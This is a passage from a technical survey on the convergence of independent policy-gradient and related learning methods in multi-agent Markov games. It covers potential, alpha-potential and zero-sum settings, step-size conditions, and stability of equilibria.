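Since M is at most D/(1−γ), the bounds for the standard gradient agree up to a constant. Ding and colleagues' update, which uses only the action values, removes the explicit factor S from the bound. It replaces S·D² with D⁴, which is smaller only when D² < S. With 10,000 states, this factor falls from 10⁶ to 10⁴ if D = 10, but rises from 10¹⁰ to 10¹² if D = 1,000. D can itself grow with the number of states. It is close to S if the initial state is uniformly distributed and some joint policy can keep play in one state nearly all the time.

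Steps much larger than the theorems allow can work in practice. Leonardos and colleagues simulated eight players who choose among four locations and prefer crowded ones. If more than four gather in one place, the game moves to a state with much lower rewards and stays there until they spread out evenly. The theorem's step size would be about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, but with 10⁻⁴ all ten runs reached the same equilibrium. With 10⁻³, learning did not converge consistently. The theorem may not cover this experiment, because the rewards form a congestion game in each state, which does not guarantee a potential for the whole game.

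### Sampled gradients

Learning from samples is much slower. Leonardos and colleagues have every player run REINFORCE with some random exploration, and show that on the order of 1/ε⁶ updates suffice in expectation. For this to hold with probability 1−δ, they need a number of updates that grows like 1/δ⁴.

*Gradient play in stochastic games* also needs about n/ε⁶ samples, but this number depends only logarithmically on δ. Between updates, all players hold their policies fixed for on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps. During these steps, each player estimates the transitions and rewards of its own induced MDP, and it calculates its gradient from these estimates. About 1/ε² updates suffice. The method assumes that, whatever the policies, play reaches every state with at least some minimum probability after a fixed number of steps.

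Ding and colleagues reduce the total to 1/ε⁵ samples, with about 1/ε² updates and 1/ε³ samples per update. Their theorem assumes that every player's action values are linear in known features, so it also covers games with infinitely many states. The best methods for a single learner need on the order of 1/ε² samples, partly because they can reuse data collected under earlier policies.

### Natural policy gradient

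Natural policy gradient multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηA_i(s, a_i)/(1−γ)), where A_i is the action's advantage, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Like Ding and colleagues' update, it has no visitation factor.

According to the literature review in Etesami (2026), *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, Fox and colleagues proved that the last policy converges to a Nash equilibrium in Markov potential games with constant learning rates. Their result gives no convergence rate, and Ding and colleagues point out that it requires the fixed points of the updates to be isolated. Sun and colleagues later reduced the number of updates from order 1/ε² to 1/ε, assuming exact policy evaluation and a positive suboptimality gap, meaning that the best action stays ahead of the next best by some margin. Convergence can still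 be slow when that margin is small.

### Allowing an error of α

Two obstacles limit the use of exact potentials, according to Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Markov α-Potential Games*. Few realistic games provably have one, and it is hard to check whether a given game does. They therefore only require that

|[V_i(π_i′, π_-i) − V_i(π)] − [Φ(π_i′, π_-i) − Φ(π)]| ≤ α

for every player, starting state and change of policy. The game's α is the smallest error that any function in a broad class of bounded, continuous functions can achieve. They prove that some function attains this minimum in every finite Markov game, so every such game is a Markov α-potential game for some α. Markov potential games have α = 0.

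A joint policy that maximises Φ from every state has a Nash gap of at most α, because no deviation raises Φ and a player's gain can exceed the change in Φ by at most α. Gradient learners follow their own gradients rather than maximising Φ, and the error α has a much larger effect in their case.

To see where it enters, split the effect of a joint update on Φ into the effects of the n players moving alone and a correction for each pair of players. The correction compares what one player's move does to Φ before and after the other player has moved. The proof replaces every change in Φ by a change in some player's value. This costs α for each player and 2α for each of the n(n−1)/2 pairs, which adds up to n²α. Instead of a guaranteed rise in Φ, each update now has

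Φ(π⁺) − Φ(π) ≥ (a positive multiple of the squared step lengths) − n²α.

Once the updates are short enough, the error can outweigh the improvement, and the proof no longer guarantees progress. Making η smaller does not help, because the proof allows for an error of n²α in every update, however short.

For the update without the visitation factor, at a suitable fixed step size, the proof by Guo and colleagues gives

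NashRegret(T) ≤ 17 · min(D, S)² · √(nA) · √(R/T + n²α) / (1−γ)³,

with the constant rounded. As T grows, R/T disappears and the bound tends to

17 · min(D, S)² · n√(nA) · √α / (1−γ)³.

This remaining gap is proportional to √α, which is much larger than α when α is small. A centralised version, in which only the player with the most to gain updates its policy, and only in one state, depends less strongly on the number of players.

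### How large α is

Etesami notes that α is at most 1/(1−γ) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. A constant potential function is enough to show this, because no change of policy can alter a player's value by more than 1/(1−γ). The Nash gap cannot exceed 1/(1−γ) either, so the bound on that gap is uninformative when α is this large.

The loop test shows how close a game comes to the ceiling. The changes in Φ around a loop of k switches add up to zero, so the players' gains can add up to at most kα. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the gains from four switches total 27, so α is at least 6.75. In the two-state game of keeping and sending, the gains around the best-response cycle are 2.5, 1, 3.5 and 2, so α is at least 2.25. When that game is equally likely to start in either state, no joint policy has a Nash gap above 3.5, so even a maximiser of the best possible Φ would have only a weak guarantee.

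In matching pennies, α reaches its maximum of 1/(1−γ). If the winner of each round gets 1 and the loser 0, the players can return to where they started in four switches, each made by the losing player, who gains 1/(1−γ) by switching. As a result, no function describes the players' incentives better than a constant does.

For gradient learning, the bound becomes vacuous long before α reaches the ceiling. The remaining gap is below 1/(1−γ) only if

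α < (1−γ)⁴ / (288 n³A · min(D, S)⁴).

With two players, two actions each, γ = 0.9 and D = 1 (the most favourable value of D), α, which can range up to 10, must be below about 2 × 10⁻⁸. The constants in such proofs are conservative, but an arbitrary general-sum game is very unlikely to meet this condition.

Games that are close to a potential game by design have smaller values of α. Suppose each player's reward is a common team reward plus a personal term between −ξ and ξ. Guo and colleagues bound α by 2ξ/(1−γ)², but a direct calculation improves this to 2ξ/(1−γ). If Φ is the discounted team reward, it differs from each player's value by at most ξ/(1−γ), so changes in Φ and changes in that value differ by at most twice that amount. With ξ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 2 instead of 20. The tighter bound also fits their numerical estimates for one such game, in which α grew much more slowly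 with γ than their bound does.

They also study Markov congestion games, in which players choose among shared resources and the total load on each resource affects the next state. Their bound on α falls like 1/n as the number of players n grows. But they also divide each player's reward by n, so the error need not become small relative to what the players can gain. This relative error does become small if the load has little effect on the transitions.

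For other games, Guo and colleagues compute an upper bound on α with a linear program that has one constraint for each combination of starting state, player and possible change of policy. There are infinitely many constraints, so a solver has to approximate them.

### Errors that shrink with the step

The error α can be as large for a tiny change of policy as for a large one, so Φ's slopes may differ considerably from those of the players' values. Maheshwari, Wu and Sastry (2024) use a stronger condition in *Convergence of Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithm in General-sum Markov Games*. They call Φ a Markov near-potential function if, when player i switches from π_i to π_i′, the change in Φ differs from the change in that player's value by at most κ‖π_i′ − π_i‖. Each player's gradient is then within κ of the corresponding part of Φ's gradient.

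For gradient play, this removes the problem with small steps. If Φ is smooth and η is small enough, an update changes Φ by at least

η Σ_i (h_i²/2 − κh_i),

where h_i is the length of player i's effective gradient. Both terms now shrink in proportion to η. Φ must rise as long as every h_i is above 2κ, so the gap that remains is proportional to κ instead of to a square root.

Every finite game has a near-potential function, because the zero function qualifies if κ is at least the fastest rate at which any player's value can change with its own policy. Maheshwari and colleagues put this rate at r_max/(1−γ)², where r_max is the largest absolute reward. They also show that a maximiser of Φ has a gap of at most κ√(2S). With rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.9 and a single state, the zero function gives a bound of 141, although the gap cannot exceed 20. As with α, the theory is informative only if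 there is a Φ with a much smaller κ.

Their convergence theorem concerns an actor-critic method instead of plain gradient steps. Each player keeps a running estimate of its action values (the critic) and slowly moves its policy in the current state towards the action that looks best (the actor). It sees only the state, its own actions and its own rewards. The critic's step sizes shrink more slowly than the actor's, so its estimates eventually keep up with the changing policies. The paper proves that the policies converge to a set of approximate equilibria whose size depends on κ. If the game has finitely many equilibria and Φ is Lipschitz, the policies end up near a single equilibrium. The theorem gives no convergence rate.

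### Finite-time results from samples

In September 2026, Etesami gave finite-time bounds for a form of natural policy gradient in α-potential games. The bounds hold with high probability when players see only the state, their own actions and their own realised costs. If players hold their policies fixed while collecting samples, the Nash regret falls as T^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. If each player instead updates after every step of one continuing run, and only in the state it has just visited, the rate is T^(−2/15), so halving this part of the regret takes about 180 times as many steps.

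Neither bound contains a mismatch coefficient, but both contain terms that don't shrink with T. These terms depend on α, on any bias in the players' estimates, and on how much one player's action can change the probabilities of the next state. In the two-state game, an action determines the next state, so this sensitivity is as large as possible. The bounds assume that play keeps returning to every state. They are tighter if Φ is the discounted value of some common reward, in which case α enters only as a single added term.

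Linear-quadratic games, in which a continuous state evolves linearly and costs are quadratic, allow faster convergence. According to Etesami's review, Plank and Zhang apply the α-potential approach to a continuous-time version with distributed policies and prove convergence at a linear rate. The limit is an exact equilibrium if the players' effects on one another are suitably symmetric, and an approximate one otherwise.

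## Zero-sum games and related classes

In a two-player zero-sum game, V_1 = −V_2, so whatever one player gains the other loses. Some of these games, such as matching pennies, have no function that rises with every joint update. But each player has a function of its own policy alone that measures how badly it could do against a worst-case opponent. If one player learns much faster than the other, the slower player's gradient steps reduce this function and lead it to an equilibrium policy.

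### The worst-case loss

Player 1 wants V_2 to be low, so V_2 can serve as its loss. Its worst-case loss is

W(π_1) = max over π_2 of V_2(π_1, π_2).

By Shapley's theorem, the lowest worst-case loss W(π_1) that player 1 can achieve equals v*, the highest V_2 that player 2 can guarantee itself. Any policy of player 1 with W(π_1) = v* forms an equilibrium with any policy that guarantees player 2 at least v*, so each player can look for its equilibrium policy separately.

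Player 1 never observes W, but its ordinary gradient follows the slope of W if player 2 is best-responding. Let π_2* be a best response to π_1. For every alternative π_1′, W(π_1′) is at least V_2(π_1′, π_2*), with equality at π_1. The difference W − V_2(·, π_2*) is therefore smallest at π_1, so if W is differentiable there, the two functions have the same gradient at that point. This is the envelope argument, or Danskin's theorem. Player 2's best response changes as π_1 moves, but this has no first-order effect on V_2 because player 2 is already maximizing it.

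W also has no suboptimal stationary points. Player 1's lowest possible loss against the fixed policy π_2* is at most v*, so W(π_1) − v* is at most player 1's gap at (π_1, π_2*). Gradient domination bounds that gap by player 1's own gradient. Therefore, if no small change to π_1 reduces W to first order, π_1 is optimal.

Daskalakis and colleagues need the gradient domination inequality to hold for each player at every joint policy, a property they call two-sided gradient domination. Here it holds with the constant C_G/(1−γ) and a small error from exploration. The inequality for player 1 rules out bad stationary points of W, and the inequality for player 2 ensures that gradient steps can bring player 2 close to a best response.

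If player 1 shows heads with probability ½ + u in matching pennies, their worst-case loss is 2|u|. When u is positive, a best-responding player 2 always shows tails, and player 1's update is u ← u − η. As a result, u moves directly to within one step of 0 instead of circling it.

### A fast and a slow player

In the theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues, both players take gradient steps. Player 2 uses a much larger step size, η_2, than player 1 and never computes a best response. The proof combines two inequalities, one for each player.

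Let Δ_t be player 2's gap at step t. W has kinks where player 2's best response changes, so the proof tracks a smoothed version W̃, its Moreau envelope. With β as the smoothness constant of the values, one update changes W̃ on average by at most

−(η_1/4)‖∇W̃‖² + 2η_1βΔ_t + (a constant) · η_1².

Player 1 therefore makes progress unless player 2 is far from a best response.

For player 2, a smoothed version of V_2 with π_1 held fixed rises at each step by an amount proportional to η_2 times its squared gradient. Player 1's move can lower it by an amount proportional to η_1, and noise costs a term of order η_2². Since values are bounded, player 2's average squared gradient over T steps is at most of order

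1/(η_2T) + η_1/η_2 + η_2.

The middle term, the drift, is small here but would be a constant with equal step sizes. The argument is no longer circular, because the bound for player 2 requires only that player 1's steps are short, even if its gradient is large. Gradient domination then bounds the average Δ_t by the square root of this expression.

The step sizes follow from these inequalities. For ‖∇W̃‖ to be of order ε, Δ_t has to be of order ε², so η_1/η_2 and η_2 must both be of order ε⁴. If the gradient noise has a fixed variance, η_1 is then of order ε⁸ and the method needs about 1/(ε²η_1) = ε⁻¹⁰ updates.

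REINFORCE is noisier because its variance grows as exploration falls. Player 1 explores with probability of order ε and player 2 with probability of order ε², since the error from player 2's exploration enters the final bound through a square root. To offset the noise, both players need smaller step sizes, with η_1 of order ε^10.5 and η_2 of order ε⁶, and learning takes about ε^−12.5 episodes. At ε = 0.1, ignoring game-dependent constants, player 1's step size is about 30,000 times smaller than player 2's.

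Matching pennies with exact gradients needs a much smaller difference between the step sizes. If both step sizes are small, the players move along ellipses on which u²/η_1 + v²/η_2 is nearly constant. They drift outwards until v reaches the edge at ±½, then settle on the ellipse that just touches that edge. On this ellipse |u| is at most ½√(η_1/η_2), so player 1's worst-case loss is at most √(η_1/η_2). If player 1's step size is a hundred times smaller than player 2's, this bound is about 0.1.

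But player 2's policy keeps swinging between always playing heads and always playing tails. Each time it reaches one of these extremes, player 1 could gain about 1 by matching it. The Nash gap therefore keeps returning to about 1, even though player 1's policy is always nearly optimal.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem bounds only the slow player's average worst-case loss over T episodes:

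E[ (1/T) Σ_t W(π_{1,t}) ] − v* ≤ ε.

It needs on the order of

A^10.75 · S^1.25 · C_G^17.5 / (ε^12.5 (1−γ)^48.5)

episodes. Halving ε multiplies this by about 5,800, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 10^48.5. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise the exponents.

The players can both find good policies by running the method again with the roles exchanged, which doubles the number of episodes. Each player can then draw one of its slow policies at random. Unlike in a potential game, the players don't have to draw from the same round, because W depends only on player 1's policy. If each policy is within ε of optimal against its worst opponent, the Nash gap of the pair is at most 2ε.

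The players must agree beforehand on which of them learns slowly, so the method is not strongly independent. If both take the same role, η_1/η_2 is 1 and the proof gives no useful bound. The step sizes in the theorem also depend on C_G, γ and the numbers of states and actions, so the players need at least rough bounds on these.

*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* takes a similar route for concave utilities, where its penalty on player 2 also removes the kinks from W.

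### The step that fails with general rewards

Suppose that the fast player 2 still maximises V_2, but V_1 is now unrelated to it. Let b(π_1) be player 2's best response. The slow player's value is then

U(π_1) = V_1(π_1, b(π_1)).

If b is smooth, the slope of U is the sum of player 1's own gradient and the effect on V_1 of the change in player 2's response. In a zero-sum game, the second term is zero because player 2's response already minimizes V_1. With general rewards, this term can have any size and sign, and player 1's gradient omits it.

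The argument about stationary points also fails. It relied on π_2* being the worst policy for player 1, which made W a maximum over π_2. U is neither a maximum nor a minimum over π_2, so player 1's gap against the current b(π_1) no longer bounds how far U is from its best value.

U can also jump. In the two-state game of keeping and sending, let player 1 be slow and send with probability p. Player 2's best response is to always keep when p is below 2/3 and to always send when p is above it. At p = 2/3 player 2 is indifferent, with a value of 4.67 either way. Player 1 is far from indifferent:

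| Player 2's response at p = 2/3 | Player 1's value | Player 2's value | Player 1's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep | 10.22 | 4.67 | 0.28 |
| Always send | 0.78 | 4.67 | 2.72 |

In a zero-sum game, player 2 cannot change player 1's value by switching between two responses that are equally good for player 2, because V_1 = −V_2. In matching pennies, the best response also jumps at u = 0, but player 1's value tends to zero as u approaches 0 from either side.

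When player 2 best-responds, player 1 raises p if it is below 2/3 and lowers it if it is above, so p ends up hovering around 2/3 while player 2 alternates between always keeping and always sending. This is also player 1's equilibrium probability, but playing it doesn't guarantee player 1 its equilibrium value of 4.67.

Giving player 1 the missing term would not lead to a Nash equilibrium either. If player 1 anticipated player 2's response, it would hold p just below 2/3 and earn almost 10.22. This solves a different problem, in which player 1 commits to a policy first and player 2 reacts. Player 1 could still earn more, 10.5, by always sending if player 2 continued to keep.

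### Looking ahead with equal step sizes

Extragradient and optimistic methods do not require roles. In the extragradient method, each player first takes a trial step along its gradient. The players then measure their gradients at the trial policies, return to their starting policies, and take the real step with the new gradients. An optimistic method has a similar effect with only one new gradient per update, because it uses the previous gradient to predict the next one.

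In matching pennies, extragradient updates spiral in towards the equilibrium instead of out. With step size η, each extragradient update multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 − 4η² + 16η⁴, while a plain gradient update multiplies it by 1 + 4η². With η = 0.1, the squared distance shrinks by 3.8% per update instead of growing by 4%.

Proofs for these methods usually assume the Minty condition. It requires a joint policy π* such that

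Σ_i g_i(π) · (π_i* − π_i) ≥ 0 for every joint policy π.

The Minty condition requires that the players' combined gradients not point away from π* at any joint policy, whereas stationarity restricts the gradients only at π*. In matching pennies, the combined gradient is perpendicular to the direction of the equilibrium, so the inner product of the two is exactly zero.

*A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the dimension and in log(1/ε) under this condition. It also proves that deciding whether a problem satisfies the condition is coNP-complete, so checking in advance is generally infeasible.

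### The ratio game

The Minty condition can fail even in zero-sum Markov games with one state. Daskalakis and colleagues show this with von Neumann's ratio game, in which the actions determine both a reward and the probability that the game stops.

| Player 1's action | Player 2's action | Payment to player 2 | Stopping probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | −1 | 0.3 |
| First | Second | 0.1 | 0.3 |
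| Second | First | −0.1 | 1 |
| Second | Second | 0 | 1 |

If the players choose their first actions with probabilities p and q, player 2's value is the expected payment per round divided by the stopping probability:

V_2 = (0.1p − 0.1q − pq) / (1 − 0.7p).

The only equilibrium is p = q = 0. At p = q = 1, player 2's gradient points towards the equilibrium with slope 3.67, but player 1's points away from it with slope 10.78. Player 1's gradient is so large because player 1 wins 1 in every round at this point and its first action also keeps the game going. The Minty sum is 3.67 − 10.78 = −7.11. No other choice of π* satisfies the condition either.

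Extragradient with a step size of 0.01 nevertheless converged from that corner. This is weak evidence for the method, because plain gradient play converges in this game too. Player 2 always does better with its second action, so q falls to zero whatever player 1 does. Player 1's slope then also points towards zero.

A second game, found by random search, is a better test. Its equilibrium is mixed, with p near 0.95 and q near 0.05. To first order, the gradients around it only rotate, as in matching pennies, so plain gradient steps move away from it. The Minty condition fails even arbitrarily close to the equilibrium. Extragradient still converged, though more slowly and with oscillations. Experiments on random games with several states also suggested convergence.

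Daskalakis and colleagues therefore posed as an open problem whether extragradient with a constant step size converges in its last iterate for every ratio game whose stopping probability stays above some positive number. No published work appears to have settled this, but there are two partial answers.

The weak Minty condition lets the sum in the Minty condition be slightly negative, by at most a small multiple of the squared gradient length. *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization* (2020) shows that a ratio game can satisfy this condition when it violates the original, but the paper's algorithm can't handle constraints such as probabilities that sum to one. Pethick, Latafat and colleagues removed that restriction in *Escaping limit cycles* (2023) with a modified extragradient method, which takes a long trial step and adapts the length of the real step.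 They allow a multiple of up to 1/(2β), where β is the Lipschitz constant of the gradients.

The ratio game that satisfies the weak condition is a mild case. Its stopping probability is 0.5 instead of 0.3 and its small payoffs are 0.49 instead of 0.1, which makes the Minty sum at the corner only −0.04. For the harder random game, *Solving Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Problems exhibiting Weak Minty Solutions* (2022) estimated a far larger violation, yet the methods it tested converged well. The weak condition therefore doesn't seem to explain the experimental results.

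The other partial answer comes from Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Policy Gradient in Multi-Player Markov Games with a Single Controller*. They multiply each player's term in the Minty sum by a positive weight. In the first ratio game, player 1's weight is its current stopping probability divided by its stopping probability at equilibrium, and player 2's is 1. At p = q = 1 the weighted sum is 3.67 − 0.3 × 10.78 = 0.43, and in general it is

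(0.1p + 0.1q − 0.07pq) / (1 − 0.7p),

which is never negative.

This works because, by the performance difference lemma, the weighted sum equals the total the two players would gain if each switched alone to its equilibrium policy. In a zero-sum game this total is never negative, because each player's equilibrium policy guarantees that player at least its equilibrium value. The plain gradient gives the wrong value for player 1's gain because it uses the current visitation, and the weight corrects for that.

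The proof requires each weight to be a product of one factor that depends on the current policies and one that depends on π*. This is possible when a single player, the controller, determines the transitions, because the corrected visitation then depends only on the controller's equilibrium policy. If both players affect the transitions, the corrected visitation depends jointly on player 1's equilibrium policy and player 2's current policy, and the weight does not factor.

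Anagnostides and colleagues prove that optimistic gradient steps reach an ε-Nash equilibrium in a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε². Their result does not settle the open problem, because it concerns a different method and requires that a single player control the transitions. In the harder random game, both players affect the stopping probability.

### More than two players

The zero-sum condition loses most of its benefit when there are more than two players. Any two-player general-sum game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who has no choice of actions and receives the negative of the sum of the other two players' rewards. Theorems for games with more than two players therefore need an assumption beyond rewards summing to zero.

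One such condition is equilibrium collapse. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the players' actions may depend on a shared random draw. A game has equilibrium collapse if, when each player keeps its own action probabilities (its marginal) from any such equilibrium but randomises independently, the resulting strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

Zero-sum networks have this property in the one-shot case. Each player in the network plays a two-player game with each of its neighbours, using the same action in all of them, and all the players' rewards add up to zero. The individual pairwise games need not be zero-sum. The proof is short:

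1. Let w_i be player i's expected reward in a coarse correlated equilibrium. Player i's reward from a fixed deviation is a sum over neighbours, so it depends only on each neighbour's marginal. No deviation against the marginals therefore earns more than w_i.
2. Player i's own marginal is one of these deviations, so when everybody plays their marginals, player i earns at most w_i.
3. The rewards add up to zero in both cases, so every player earns exactly w_i from the marginals. By the first step, no player can gain by deviating.

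If rewards depended on three players' actions at once, the first step would fail, because a deviating player's reward would depend on how the other players' actions were correlated.

Finding stationary equilibria in Markov games can be PPAD-hard even with equilibrium collapse, so Anagnostides and colleagues also assume a single controller. Under both conditions, optimistic policy gradient with exact gradients finds a stationary ε-Nash equilibrium in a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε², for any number of players. Their proof requires the weighted Minty inequality to hold only on average over the run.

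In September 2026, Ma (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*, proved a last-iterate result that allows several controllers. In each round, chance picks one of the controllers, whose action then determines the next state. Every controller must be a neighbour of all other players. The method adds an entropy bonus to optimistic updates that multiply each action's probability by an exponential of its estimated value. For N players, H rounds and A actions each, the final policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium after about

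N²H³ log A / ε

iterations, up to logarithmic factors. Halving ε roughly doubles the time, as it does for the same kind of entropy-regularised method in two-player zero-sum Markov games.

The theorem applies only to games with a fixed number of rounds, where policies may differ from round to round and errors in the values can be bounded by working backwards from the last round. Finding stationary equilibria in the infinite-horizon version is PPAD-hard. The players in Ma's setting also know the rewards and transitions and see one another's policies after each update, so they are not independent learners in the sense used for policy gradient.

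### Last-iterate results from samples

For two-player zero-sum games, independent learners that see only samples can now reach equilibrium in their last iterate. The best rate so far comes from Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, published in October. Each player observes the state, its own action and its own reward along one continuing run. The players don't communicate, and both follow the same rule. With high probability, the sum of the two players' gaps after t steps is at most of order

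(A_1 + A_2)(H + 1)^{1/4} / ((1−γ)^{9/4} t^{1/4}),

up to logarithmic factors, at every step and from every starting state. Here H is a bound on the expected time to get from any state to any other under any stationary policies.

Under Zhang's bound, reducing the error tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many steps. In 2023, Cai and colleagues proved the previous guarantee for every step of a run. Their error bound shrinks slightly more slowly than t^(−1/9), so the same reduction takes at least a billion times as many steps. Earlier methods achieved t^(−1/8), but only for the final policy of a longer procedure. Zhang's rate matches the one that Fiegel and colleagues obtained for matrix games in 2026.

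Zhang's learners estimate each state's equilibrium value and use these estimates to define a matrix game in every state, whereas a policy gradient learner evaluates actions assuming that everyone will keep their current policies. At each visit to a state, Zhang's learners take a small step to improve their policy for that state's game. They hold the value estimates fixed until play has visited every state, then update them by a strictly limited amount.

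Because the players' interests are opposed, a zero-sum matrix game has a single value, which changes by no more than the largest change in its payoffs. Recomputing the state values from the local games therefore multiplies errors by at most the discount factor γ. A general-sum matrix game may have several equilibria with different values, so it doesn't give a single value to use in computing the values of earlier states.

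Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026), in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, proved that a single learning rule converges both in two-player zero-sum games and in games where any number of players share one reward. Each player updates its action values quickly, its policy more slowly and its state values slowest of all, so no player has to learn more slowly than the others. The policies approach an equilibrium up to an error proportional to the exploration rate. Each policy update moves towards a best response instead of following a gradient.

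Players that can compute more converge much faster. *Symmetric Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Li, 2026) modifies simultaneous policy iteration, which is known to cycle. In each round, the method evaluates the current joint policy and then solves a regularised matrix game in every state, with less regularisation than in the previous round. It comes within ε of equilibrium after about log(1/ε)/(1−γ)² rounds. But solving these games requires the value of every joint action, which an independent learner never sees.

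## Behaviour near an equilibrium: attraction and repulsion

Whether gradient play returns to an equilibrium after a small disturbance depends only on the gradients nearby, so it can be studied in any general-sum game, whereas the convergence theorems for potential and zero-sum games rely on the structure of the whole game. In finite Markov games, gradient play returns to equilibria where every player has a single best action in each state, but generally not to equilibria where players randomise.

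### Whether the gradients point back

Let v(π) be all the players' gradients stacked into one vector, and let x = π − π* be the displacement from an equilibrium π*. For a small step size η, one update changes the squared distance to π* by at most about 2η v(π) · x, so the players move closer if v(π) · x is negative. Giannou and colleagues call π* stable if v(π) · x is negative at every other joint policy close enough to π*. The Minty condition is a similar requirement that applies to all joint policies, not only those near π*.

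For small x,

v(π) · x ≈ v(π*) · x + xᵀJx,

where J is the Jacobian of v at π*. The first term is never positive, because an equilibrium is first-order stationary. If it is negative, it outweighs the second term close to π*. J matters only in directions where the first term is zero. Even there, only its symmetric part counts, because xᵀKx = 0 for the antisymmetric part K.

Giannou and colleagues rank equilibria by how strongly the gradients point back toward them. In the table, μ is a positive number, and each property implies the one below it.

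| Type of equilibrium | Requirement for π near π* |
|---|---|
| Strict | v(π) · x ≤ −μ‖x‖ |
| Second-order stationary | v(π) · x ≤ −μ‖x‖² |
| Stable | v(π) · x < 0 unless x = 0 |
| Nash | v(π*) · x ≤ 0 |

The paper defines second-order stationarity by requiring xᵀJx to be negative in every direction, but a strict equilibrium can fail this condition. In the coordination game where matching on A pays 2 and matching on B pays 1, suppose both players move probability d from A to B. Then v(π*) · x = −4d and xᵀJx = +6d². Their sum is negative until d reaches 2/3, the mixed equilibrium. The theorems use the inequality in the table, which strict equilibria satisfy.

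### Equilibria at which players randomise

Giannou and colleagues don't know of a simple example of an equilibrium that is second-order stationary but not strict, or of an argument that such an equilibrium can't exist. For ordinary rewards, a short argument shows that none exists if play visits every state.

Suppose player i is indifferent at equilibrium between an action it uses and another action in the same state. Both actions are optimal in its induced MDP, so if player i alone shifts some probability from one to the other, its value stays constant and its gradient has no component in that direction. The other players' policies are unchanged, so v(π) · x is zero and the equilibrium is not stable. Every stable equilibrium is therefore strict, and the top three rows of the table describe the same equilibria. With an entropy bonus, the rows would no longer describe the same equilibria, because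 the bonus makes a player's objective curve downwards between two equally good actions.

An equilibrium that fails this test may still attract the players, because their distance from it could rise for a while but shrink in the long run. The eigenvalues of J are more informative. If they all have negative real parts, small steps bring the players back to the equilibrium.

An equilibrium where every player uses all its actions does not attract independent policy gradient. At such an equilibrium, a player's value does not depend on its own policy while the other players' policies are fixed, so the diagonal blocks of J, the Jacobian of the players' joint gradient, are zero. The eigenvalues of J therefore sum to zero. If some eigenvalue has a positive real part, the equilibrium repels in that direction. If all the eigenvalues are imaginary, the players circle the equilibrium and steps of fixed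 size carry them outwards. The only exception is the degenerate case where every eigenvalue is zero.

With the probability of one action per player as coordinates, the eigenvalues at the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game are ±3, so this equilibrium is a saddle. At the only stationary equilibrium of the two-state game of keeping and sending, they are about ±3.9i. With η = 0.1, a suitably weighted squared distance from that equilibrium grows by about 4% per update.

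*Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that in Markov potential games, strict equilibria are strict local maxima of the potential function, and fully mixed equilibria are saddle points unless the function is constant.

### Learning from samples near a strict equilibrium

REINFORCE is at its noisiest near a strict equilibrium, because such an equilibrium is deterministic. If player i takes a uniformly random action with probability ε, every action keeps a probability of at least ε/A_i, and the estimator's variance is at most

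24A_i² / (ε(1−γ)⁴).

With two actions, γ = 3/4 and ε = 0.1, this still allows a typical error of about 500 in a gradient whose length is at most 22.6. Less exploration reduces the bias but increases the noise.

Giannou and colleagues therefore shrink both the steps and the exploration. At episode n, the step size is proportional to n^(−p) and the exploration probability to n^(−r). The bias has a finite total effect if p + r > 1. The noise contributes the squared step size times the variance at each episode, and these contributions have a finite sum if 2p − r > 1. Some r satisfies both conditions only if p > 2/3. In addition, p can be at most 1, because otherwise the steps would shrink too fast to cover the remaining distance.

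Under these conditions, players who start close enough to a stable equilibrium converge to it with probability at least 1−δ, for any δ > 0, if the steps are small enough from the start. The guarantee covers the last iterate. Convergence can't be certain, because a run of bad estimates can push the players out of the equilibrium's neighbourhood, and they may never return.

The expected squared distance to a second-order stationary equilibrium falls like 1/√n when p = 1 and r = 1/2, given that the players stay nearby and the step-size constant is large enough. Each update removes a share of the squared distance proportional to 1/n, while the noise adds about n^(−2) × n^(1/2) = n^(−3/2). The two effects balance when the squared distance is of order n^(−1/2). The distance therefore falls like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many episodes. With unbiased estimates of bounded variance,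 the squared distance falls like 1/n, and with exact gradients and a suitable fixed step size, it shrinks geometrically.

Giannou and colleagues suggest combining this result with the global theorem for potential games. The players would use a constant step size for much of training, then decrease it like 1/n once they are probably near an equilibrium.

At a deterministic equilibrium, a small change to the algorithm lets the players arrive exactly, after finitely many updates. With ordinary projection, a player at the corner of its policy set leaves it whenever one estimate points the wrong way. Under lazy projection, each player keeps a running total y_i of all its steps and projects only to obtain its policy:

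y_i ← y_i + η_n ĝ_i, π_i = Proj(y_i),

where ĝ_i is the estimated gradient. Suppose player i has two actions in a state and the total for the better one is ahead by 50. Any lead of at least 1 projects to always choosing that action, so an estimate that cuts the lead to 47 changes nothing.

If the starting totals lie in a suitable open set, then, again with probability at least 1−δ, the policies equal the equilibrium from some episode onwards. The players still explore with a shrinking probability, so their behaviour is not yet exactly deterministic. For p < 1, the policies reach the equilibrium after at most order (MSA/(cη))^{1/(1−p)} episodes, where M measures the initial distance and c is the smallest payoff advantage of an equilibrium action. With p = 3/4, halving c multiplies this bound by 16.

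### How close is close enough

*Gradient play in stochastic games* gives an explicit neighbourhood for exact gradients. Let Δ be the smallest value, over all players and states, of d_π*(s)/(1−γ) times the advantage of the equilibrium action over the next best. Measure the distance D between two joint policies by adding up the absolute differences between a player's action probabilities in a state and taking the largest such sum over all players and states. Gradient play reaches the strict equilibrium from any start with

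D ≤ Δ(1−γ)³ / (8nS Σ_i A_i),

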